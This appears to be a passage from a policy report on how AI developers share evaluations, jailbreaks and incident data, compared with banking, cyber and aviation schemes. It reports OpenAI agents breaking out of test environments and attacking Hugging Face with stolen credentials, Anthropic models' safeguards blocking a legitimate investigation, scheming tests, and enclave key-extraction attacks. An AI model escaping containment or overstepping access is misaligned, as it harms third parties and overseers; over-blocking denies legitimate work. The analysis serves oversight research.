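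Computing overhead seems a smaller obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, though their source is a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which sells the chips, rather than a measurement from the pilot. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. If six developers each brought one model and one test, and every model took every rival's test, they would have 30 evaluations to approve. The calls would take 14 hours at 28 minutes each, not counting legal review, which presumably took Google longer than 28 minutes. A standard test program that everyone approved once would save most of this work.

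### Certified scores and mathematical proofs

An enclave can also help a developer convince people who took no part in the test that its score is genuine. In an attestable audit, the enclave signs a certificate that contains the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading program. A competitor could check the signature without seeing the model or the questions. If the developer later claimed the same score for a different model, that model's hash wouldn't match the one in the certificate.

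To know that customers are getting the certified model, people would also need attestations from the computers that serve it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions are approved. The paper cites this service and similar work at Anthropic as signs that running language models in enclaves is becoming practical.

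A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance without special hardware, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company. The developer publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. It then proves that a model with those weights gave certain answers, or reached a certain score, without revealing the weights. But the proof has to cover every step of the model's arithmetic, so producing it takes many times more computing than running the model. An enclave is therefore more realistic for a long evaluation of a frontier model.

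Neither method stops a developer from choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best score. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points, the best score would be about six points too high on average, even if every score had a genuine certificate. To reveal this selection, developers could number every run in advance and disclose how many they had made.

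A certificate also can't show whether the model saw the questions in training. *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI in which outside evaluators queried a private training set without gaining access to the sensitive data. An evaluator could use a similar system to search for its own questions, as long as it could hide the search terms from the data's owner, since they would reveal the test.

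### When the host has a stake in the result

Academic researchers have recently shown that someone with access to a server can recover secrets from an enclave, without the chip manufacturer's help, by fitting an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. These attacks weaken the claim by Trask and colleagues that a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees.

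The attacks work because server processors, to save time, commonly encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value. The device records those values, and an attacker can work out secrets from the repetitions. Some researchers have recovered keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine enclave, and the other side would upload its model or its test to the attacker.

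Chip manufacturers generally don't promise to protect enclaves from people with physical access, so an enclave is a much weaker safeguard against the company that owns the building than against a remote hacker. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that checked the attestation. There is no sign that Google tampered with anything, but the technology alone couldn't have ruled that out.

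Neutral hosts are scarce because the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI. Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic. A smaller data centre could host the server, sealed and monitored by cameras, with staff from both sides present, but this would bring back some of the inconvenience that enclaves were supposed to remove.

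The model's owner is probably the best host for most tests, because stolen weights would let a thief run the model indefinitely, whereas an evaluator can replace leaked questions. The evaluator could also limit its losses by using only part of its question set each time. But leaked questions about biological weapons could do harm even after the evaluator had replaced them, so a government laboratory or another secure site that neither company controls would be safer for those tests.

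### Testing each other's public models

Developers can avoid nearly all of this setup by testing models that are already on sale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

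| What OpenAI tested | What it found | Why the comparison is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly | The test was too easy to separate them |
| Obeying the operator over a user who contradicts it | The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 | Testers had designed the prompts to defeat OpenAI's models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini | In one scenario, they matched o3 after allowing for grading errors |
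| Answering factual questions without browsing | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but gave more false answers | The ranking depends on how one counts refusals |
| Scheming, such as deceiving the user to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall | Letting a model reason first didn't always help |

The way refusals are counted can change which model looks more accurate. Suppose model A declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 20 of the other 30 wrong, while model B declines 10 and gets 50 of the other 90 wrong. Model A gave fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of its answers were wrong (67%, compared with 56% for model B). Each developer could therefore choose the measure that favoured its own model.

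In its half of the exercise, Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It rated o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic said that no single team could think of every useful scenario, VentureBeat reported, and OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of unusual subjects such as whistleblowing. The best argument for the exercise may be that a rival's tests can expose problems a company hadn't thought to look for, even if the scores aren't easily comparable.

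However, by the time the findings were published, OpenAI had already begun to replace its tested models with GPT-5, launched earlier that month. OpenAI's tests also ran on Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could have seen the questions.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data. The companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons, according to coverage that Ehsan cites. He himself suggests that the risk of distillation was one obstacle. This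 fits the promise not to keep data, which would be hard to verify without something like an enclave.

Developers can also test rivals' public models without a deal. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in simulations of harmful behaviour by AI agents. A company that tests this way has to work with the public service's safeguards, and it can't learn about a rival's next model until it is on sale.

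### A score, a threshold or a full report

Developers could match the form of a result to the harm it might do. This is one possible division:

| Result | What to share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of public models, such as flattery or deception | A full report with scores and examples | Everyone |
| How well safeguards resist jailbreaks | The score and the successful methods | The model's owner first, then others with the same weakness |
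| Dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model | Whether it has crossed an agreed threshold | Other developers and government testers |
| Dangerous biological or chemical knowledge | Whether it has crossed a threshold, without the questions | Government testers, then developers that need the warning |
| How the developer ran a test | A full description, without secret questions | Everyone |

Reporting just whether a model's score passes a threshold hides how far ahead the model is, provided the developers fix the threshold beforehand. Otherwise, a rival could ask whether the score was above 50, then above 75, and so on, and work out any whole-number percentage from seven answers. The timing of an announcement can also reveal that a new model is nearly ready. Developers could make that harder to infer by all reporting on the same date each quarter, even when they have nothing to report, though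 they would need to report urgent dangers sooner.

Reporting only a yes or no can also make a result look more certain than it is. On a test of 200 questions, a model that would get 48% right in the long run has about a three-in-ten chance of reaching a 50% threshold by luck. The developers would need to agree on the number of questions and attempts, and to repeat any test with a score near the threshold.

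Whether an evaluation report is published in full depends on who controls the text. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Both companies had recently said that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), OpenAI said it usually removed secret details and let evaluators disclose when it had made large cuts.

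One proposal in those talks was to ban evaluators from working at two companies at once, so that they couldn't carry secrets from one to the other. The ban would also make scores harder to compare, because an evaluator who works at both companies can more easily run the same test in the same way on both companies' models.

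## The channels AI developers use now

AI developers already exchange some records, though they seem to rely more on contracts and personal contacts than on the tools described so far. The main organised channel is an agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government testers also see some models before release, and three of the developers are planning their own standards body.

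### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The FMF began by passing on warnings case by case. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats, the FMF helped to notify researchers at other members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Over about a year, it also worked out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and which legal protections they needed. All the members signed in March 2025. Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers three categories of information:

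| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Suspected attackers; their methods; technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or chemical weapons; hacking; acting autonomously |

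These categories may leave out some misuse that developers see. The FMF defines a threat as something aimed at the model itself. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam emails is attacking other people, so a warning about the fraudster's account might not qualify. The FMF says it kept the scope narrow so that the teams working on the most serious risks would get information they could act on.

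Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. Suppose one member shares a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Another member might use it in these ways:

| Permitted purpose | Possible use of the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build up a profile of the group behind it |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag prompts that resemble it |
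| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether its own systems have the same weakness |
| Safeguards | Block it |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone uses it successfully |
| Model evaluations | Add it to the tests for new models |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar examples and train a model to refuse them |
| Safety research | Study why it works |
| Safety guidance | Revise the company's internal safety policies |

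Using the jailbreak in a sales pitch to the rival's customers would break these rules, and the rival would probably hear about it. Other breaches would be much harder to notice. If one company shared a set of difficult hacking problems it wrote to test for danger, another company's engineers could use them to decide what to train their next model on, and only the recipient would know. The FMF hasn't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone checks how members use the information or what happens to a member that misuses it.

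### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity.

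The agreement would allow members to share technical traces of an attack, but the examples don't include account details or network addresses. Developers need that data most when countering distillation, a subject that antitrust worries had kept the members from even discussing.

By May the Frontier Model Forum was calling the first year's results "promising" and saying that the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. This may well be true, but the FMF depends on those companies for support and has published no independent evidence. It hasn't disclosed how many items members shared, how many led to a change, or how long the changes took. The Tech Coalition, by contrast, publishes yearly counts of the signals in Lantern and of the accounts that members acted against. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members exchange information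 daily or share only a few files a year.

The FMF's director, Chris Meserole, has argued that channels for frontier AI should focus on "signal rather than volume" (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A large increase in signals at Lantern did not produce more results, which supports his view. But the FMF could publish measures other than volume, such as the typical number of days between a warning and a fix. That figure would reveal little about any one member and would show whether warnings arrive in time to be useful.

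The FMF also wants to let other companies take part. In February it said it intended to run a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but it named no companies and gave no date. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and in testimony in June, Meserole described the FMF's members as the parties to it.

For now, a developer that needs to warn or question a company outside the group has to contact it directly. Companies can also handle urgent or delicate matters that the agreement doesn't cover this way. Anthropic, for instance, had other companies confirm some of its findings about distillation. Direct contact can be quick, but it depends on somebody knowing whom to ask and suspecting that the other company has relevant information.

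### Government testers and incident schemes

Some developers give governments access to models that their competitors can't see. In the United States, they deal with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. In his testimony, Meserole cited a May 2026 Guardian report on a deal involving Google, Microsoft and xAI to review models for national security before release. The deal gave xAI, now called SpaceXAI, a channel to the government even though it isn't a member of the FMF.

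UK AISI also tests frontier models through voluntary arrangements. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which any other developer could read.

A government tester that works with several developers can run the same test on all their models, including unreleased ones. It could then warn a company that its next model will probably have a dangerous ability that a rival's model already has. But each arrangement is between one developer and one government, and a developer is unlikely to grant access if the tester can pass its secrets on. Competitors may therefore learn about a result only when the tester publishes it. In the US, developers also worry that the public could see what they tell an agency. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on when the public might get access to this information.

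California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Other developers will learn something from these, but far too late to block an attack. The state is still putting the law into practice, and its choices could influence AI policy elsewhere, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum said in slides for a government workshop in May that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

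Two other schemes are meant for a much wider group than frontier developers. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched an AI incident-sharing initiative in October 2024. Organisations send MITRE accounts of attacks on AI systems or failures in them, and trusted contributors receive anonymised versions. A bank whose customer-service chatbot leaked account details could warn other banks this way without giving its name. Anonymity would protect a frontier developer less, because there are so few that the details of an incident could identify the company.

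The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, modelled on those that banks and other industries use to exchange security warnings. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. It would mainly serve operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, which need to know about AI-related threats but don't build frontier models.

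Experts disagree about whether new institutions are needed. Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels, because that would be faster and more effective than starting from scratch. His own organisation runs one of them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Building dedicated systems for sharing incidents and threat information came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The group was small, but the high ranking for importance suggests its members didn't think the existing channels were enough.

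### The planned standards body

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and said it saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the companies were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems.

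The result may be a new organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* in The Information. They had originally wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order for a public–private body, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese summary of the same report (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

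The plans that have become public give SAFA four main tasks. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

None of these tasks amounts to a shared store of misuse signals or jailbreaks. The incident rules come closest, but it isn't clear from the reports what they would require. If SAFA only wrote a template for each company's own public statements, it would help developers agree on what to count and make incidents easier to compare, but it wouldn't pool any data. If developers had to send their incident reports to SAFA, it would hold a joint record, and someone would have to decide which members could read it.

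The working group also hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. According to 李, some of its members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted to add more tests, but they hadn't agreed on how to divide the work. If SAFA did run tests, it would hold results on competing companies' unreleased models, and the companies would need to trust its staff with their launch plans.

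So it matters who would run it. The working group discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific advisers. The three companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Other names on the list included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano knows the subject well, but he would be advising on standards for OpenAI, a company he has close ties to. The group had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

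Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modeling their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. A federal agency supervises FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, SAFA would start without government supervision, and nobody has explained how it would enforce its rules. If SAFA lacked powers like FINRA's, a company that disliked a reporting rule could leave.

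There seem to have been no public developments since late September. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would help, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

### How news of the Hugging Face break-in spread

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how developers share information in an emergency. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also says that it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

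OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI. It didn't yet know that it was the source. On 19 July it worked out that its models had broken through its internal defences, and began cancelling the login credentials they had taken. Some of those credentials belonged to Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI asked for help in cancelling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, because the intruder had used them in the attack. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. These details come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

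| Date in 2026 | Who informed whom | Route |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face informed law enforcement | Report |
| 16 July | Hugging Face informed the public | Blog post |
| 16 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected it | Direct contact |
| 20 July | Hugging Face told OpenAI that the intruder had used the credentials | Direct contact |
| By 21 July | OpenAI told a software supplier about a flaw its models had exploited | Direct contact |
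| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Public statement |
| 27 July | Hugging Face published a detailed account, with help from OpenAI | Blog post |
| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on other services, and promised to keep notifying the services' owners | Public statement and direct contact |
| 5 August | OpenAI described the events to security specialists | Conference talk |
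| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | Public report |

A blog post and a request for help solved the case seven days after the attack ended. On 20 July, the companies in effect compared the credentials that OpenAI's models had taken with the ones that Hugging Face had cancelled. They could have done this on 16 July if they had had a routine for it. Even plain hashes might have been safe enough, because access tokens are usually long random strings, so nobody can recover them by hashing every possibility, as they could with phone numbers. Hugging Face could have sent the hashes to every large developer and asked each to search its logs. This would have worked only if OpenAI had kept searchable records of what its models took, and the search might have missed any credentials that the models had disguised.

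Such a request couldn't have gone through the FMF agreement as it stood, because Hugging Face isn't a member. OpenAI could have used the agreement to warn the other five members once it knew what had happened, but there is no public record of whether it did. OpenAI (2026) doesn't say in its July statement or updates that it notified the FMF or any government agency, though it may have told them privately. Forlini also found it unclear whether and when the FBI had heard from Hugging Face.

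Both companies had to add to or correct what they first published. OpenAI initially gave few details about the unreleased model involved, then explained a week later that it was an internal prototype the company had never meant to release. Hugging Face amended its detailed account to clarify that the intruder had got into a service run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and that Modal's own systems were secure. The FMF has warned that tight deadlines for incident reports make them unreliable, and these corrections support its point. But Hugging Face's first post prompted OpenAI to get in touch within a day, even though it lacked the most important fact, the attacker's identity. An early report can help as long as readers know that it is provisional.

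Developers might have learned something useful even before the attack. When OpenAI published its technical report, Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The FMF wants companies to share near misses like these voluntarily. But companies can share only the warnings they recognise, and OpenAI hadn't understood what these meant.

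While investigating the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access to its models. Developers could agree in advance on how the victim of an attack can prove who it is.

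The lessons also reached security teams unofficially. On 27 July a group of corporate security chiefs released its own analysis, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of them had reviewed. Outside experts were also checking OpenAI's account. OpenAI had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its understanding of the models' actions, and was working with two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, on a separate assessment of the models' behaviour. The non-profits planned to publish both their findings and the terms on which they had worked. Readers need to know those terms to judge how independent the assessment was.

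### Who sees the data and who is left out

The channels differ in how far the original records travel and in who controls them:

| Channel | Who sees the original data | Who decides what goes further | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Members that receive it | The contributing member, within the agreement's limits | SpaceXAI, start-ups, Chinese developers and most other developers of open-weight models |
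| Direct contact | The companies involved | Whichever company holds the data | Companies without the right contacts |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Government testers | The tester and the developer, under their arrangement | Competitors, unless the tester publishes |
| MITRE's scheme | MITRE | MITRE, which removes identifying details | Organisations that aren't trusted contributors |
| Public reports | The company that investigates | The same company | Nobody, but readers get only the published version |
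| Planned standards body | Undecided | Undecided | Meta and many open-weight developers, at first |

SpaceXAI's absence probably harms the FMF more than any other company's. The distillation campaigns also targeted SpaceXAI's Grok models, so the FMF's members can't fully understand the campaigns without it. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, quickly endorsed Amodei's call for restraint, but the reports on SAFA name only the other three companies as organisers.

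Start-ups have less to contribute because they have fewer users and may build their products on a larger company's model. They may also be the least able to discover a jailbreak or a fraud ring on their own. The FMF plans to share some of its tools and guidance with the wider industry, which would help small companies without giving them the original records. Interest in common rules extends beyond the largest developers. Another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had more than 120 members by August 2026 and proposed its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

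These channels work poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When someone misuses a downloaded model on their own computer, its developer doesn't see the prompts and has no account to close, so it has few misuse signals to share and can't do much with other companies' signals. A warning about a jailbreak can help the developer train a safer successor, but people can keep using the old version. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers do have accounts and logs, so they may be more useful members than some developers.

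李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-weight developers, who would have little say in its standards. SAFA's first round of evaluations would not cover Meta or many of those developers, but SAFA could apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. They might then have to follow reporting rules written by three of their competitors.

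US developers have good reason to keep Chinese developers out of any exchange of misuse signals, because those accused of distillation could use a list of flagged accounts to learn which of their own accounts to abandon. That reason doesn't apply to every kind of data. A jailbreak that gets instructions for a biological weapon out of Claude may also work on a Chinese model, and a warning about it could protect people everywhere. US developers could send such a warning through a government, or share it once they had fixed their own models, without revealing how they detect distillation.

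## What pooling achieved in banking, cybersecurity and aviation

Banks, security firms and airlines were pooling sensitive records long before AI developers signed their first agreement to do the same. The seven schemes below range from private requests between two companies to a central store of every participant's data.

| Scheme | Who sends what | Who holds it | What participants get back | Legal protection |
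|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b), US, 2001 | Financial firms ask one another about suspicious customers | The firms that ask and answer | An answer, if the other firm chooses to give one | A safe harbour from liability |
| COSMIC, Singapore, 2024 | Six banks share details of customers who show enough warning signs | A platform run by the financial regulator | Other banks' warnings | A dedicated law |
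| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), 2020 to 2024 | Five banks sent records of customers' payments | A company the banks had set up | Alerts about suspicious patterns | None of its own |
| FS-ISAC, US and international, 1999 | Financial firms send warnings and technical traces of cyberattacks | A non-profit funded by its members | Other members' warnings and analysis by its staff | Liability protection under a 2015 US law |
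| Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), US, 2016 | Companies and agencies send technical traces of attacks | The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA | A continuous feed of everyone's traces | The same 2015 law |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), US, 1976 | Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses | NASA | Safety alerts and a public database | The regulator waives penalties for most accidental violations |
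| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), US, 2007 | Airlines send flight data and employees' safety reports | MITRE, the non-profit that also runs an AI incident scheme | Their own rates beside the average | Limits on the regulator's use of the data against them |

### Banks and suspicious customers

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives financial firms a safe harbour, or legal protection within stated limits, for sharing information with each other. They may share it to identify or report possible money laundering or terrorist activity, which can include fraud, according to *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious activity. The scheme has no central database, so a registered bank that notices odd transfers to an account elsewhere asks the other bank what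 it knows.

FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting* states that more than 7,000 firms, including banks, brokers and casinos, had registered by the end of 2020. That year, 1,523 firms filed 17,384 suspicious activity reports that mentioned a 314(b) request, up from 15,861 reports in 2019. In most of these cases, either the answer to a request had helped the firm's investigation, or another firm's request had prompted it to examine its own customer. Requests that prompt a firm to examine a customer are especially useful, because the firm might not have looked otherwise.

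US firms file more than two million suspicious activity reports a year, and fewer than 1% mentioned section 314(b). A report also isn't proof of a crime. Among the cases that law enforcement agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2021 awards, FinCEN found eight reports that had drawn on 314(b) sharing. The figures are good evidence that firms use 314(b), but weak evidence of how much crime it stops.

Many banks were also wary of sharing information about suspected fraud because they doubted that the safe harbour covered it, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. FinCEN issued guidance to settle the point on 12 June 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). The law had passed nearly 25 years earlier, and no court has yet tested FinCEN's interpretation. When the limits of a legal protection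 are unclear, companies may therefore share much less than the law allows.

In April 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched a central information-sharing platform called COSMIC with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Standard Chartered, Citibank and HSBC. A bank may share the details of a customer whose warning signs pass set thresholds, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. The platform covers misuse of companies and other legal entities, misuse of trade finance, and funding for weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets Amendment Act 2023* explains that sharing is voluntary and that a 2023 law sets out when banks may do it and how they must protect legitimate customers.

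In COSMIC's first year, the shared information led to the closure of more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and the discovery of two suspicious networks, according to Sun's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (2026). The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended expanding the platform. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that MAS plans to add more banks and cover more kinds of risk by about 2028.

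There seems to be no public count of how many of those customers had done nothing wrong. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS recognises the danger of "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers who merely look risky. According to The Edge Singapore, a bank should therefore not drop a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on its watchlist. Lantern's members follow a similar rule.

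The Dutch scheme pooled far more data. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded TMNL in July 2020 (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). It searched their combined payments for patterns that a single bank would miss. If a launderer moves money from bank A to bank B, then to bank C and back to A, each bank sees one ordinary payment arrive and another leave. Combining the three banks' records reveals the loop.

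Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) pointed out that if TMNL flagged a payment without an explanation, the bank might be unable to investigate it, because the suspicious pattern lay partly in other banks' records. But a full explanation could disclose those banks' customers. There seems to be no public count of the cases TMNL detected, so it is hard to say how well it handled this problem.

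Objections to the scale of the monitoring ended the scheme. Critics, including the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, called it "mass surveillance" and a "dragnet", according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. A government bill would have let banks pool all customers' transactions except private individuals' payments below €100. The Council advised ministers to drop the pooling provision because they hadn't shown that it was necessary or proportionate. A ministry note published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, interpreted this as an objection of principle that extra safeguards could not overcome.

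The EU then adopted narrower rules. They allow such pooling for higher-risk customers and for people about whom a firm needs more information, according to the Dutch government's comparison (*Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*, Officiële Bekendmakingen). In July 2024 the five banks decided that TMNL's model was incompatible with the new regulation and began to wind TMNL down (O'Donoghue 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

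Better cryptography might not have saved TMNL, since its critics objected to monitoring everyone at all. AI developers could face the same objection if they used private set intersection to check one company's banned accounts against another's entire customer list. Comparing only accounts that both companies already suspect would be closer to COSMIC. The EU rules also give some schemes more room than before by letting different kinds of financial firms pool data. Projective Group expects new partnerships as a result (*EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*, 2025).

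### Sector centres and the US government's feed

US industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres in the late 1990s, after a presidential directive encouraged them to. The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, has thousands of member firms in dozens of countries. A member that detects an attack can send in the technical traces, such as the network addresses the attacker used, without revealing its name to other members. FS-ISAC's analysts add what they know and pass on the warning.

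The sender also chooses how widely the warning may be shared, using labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits it to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets them pass it on within their organisation and to clients who need it, green allows sharing across the wider security community, and clear allows publication. AI developers could adopt these labels as they are. They might label a working jailbreak red and a general description of how resellers open accounts green.

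FS-ISAC's members exchanged details of attacks in 2012 and 2013, when attackers flooded one US bank's website after another with traffic, so banks that hadn't been hit yet could prepare for methods that others had seen. But the exchanges are confidential, and there seems to be no independent estimate of how many attacks they have prevented. A stopgap measure keeps the liability protections for sharing such information in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). This suggests that they value the exchange, though companies would probably welcome legal protection in any case.

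Auditors have examined the government's own feed much more closely. CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to distribute threat indicators, such as malicious network addresses, in a format that security software can read. A program checks each submission for personal information and refers doubtful cases to an analyst, who removes anything unrelated to the threat. Participants pay nothing. The table shows the figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

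| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

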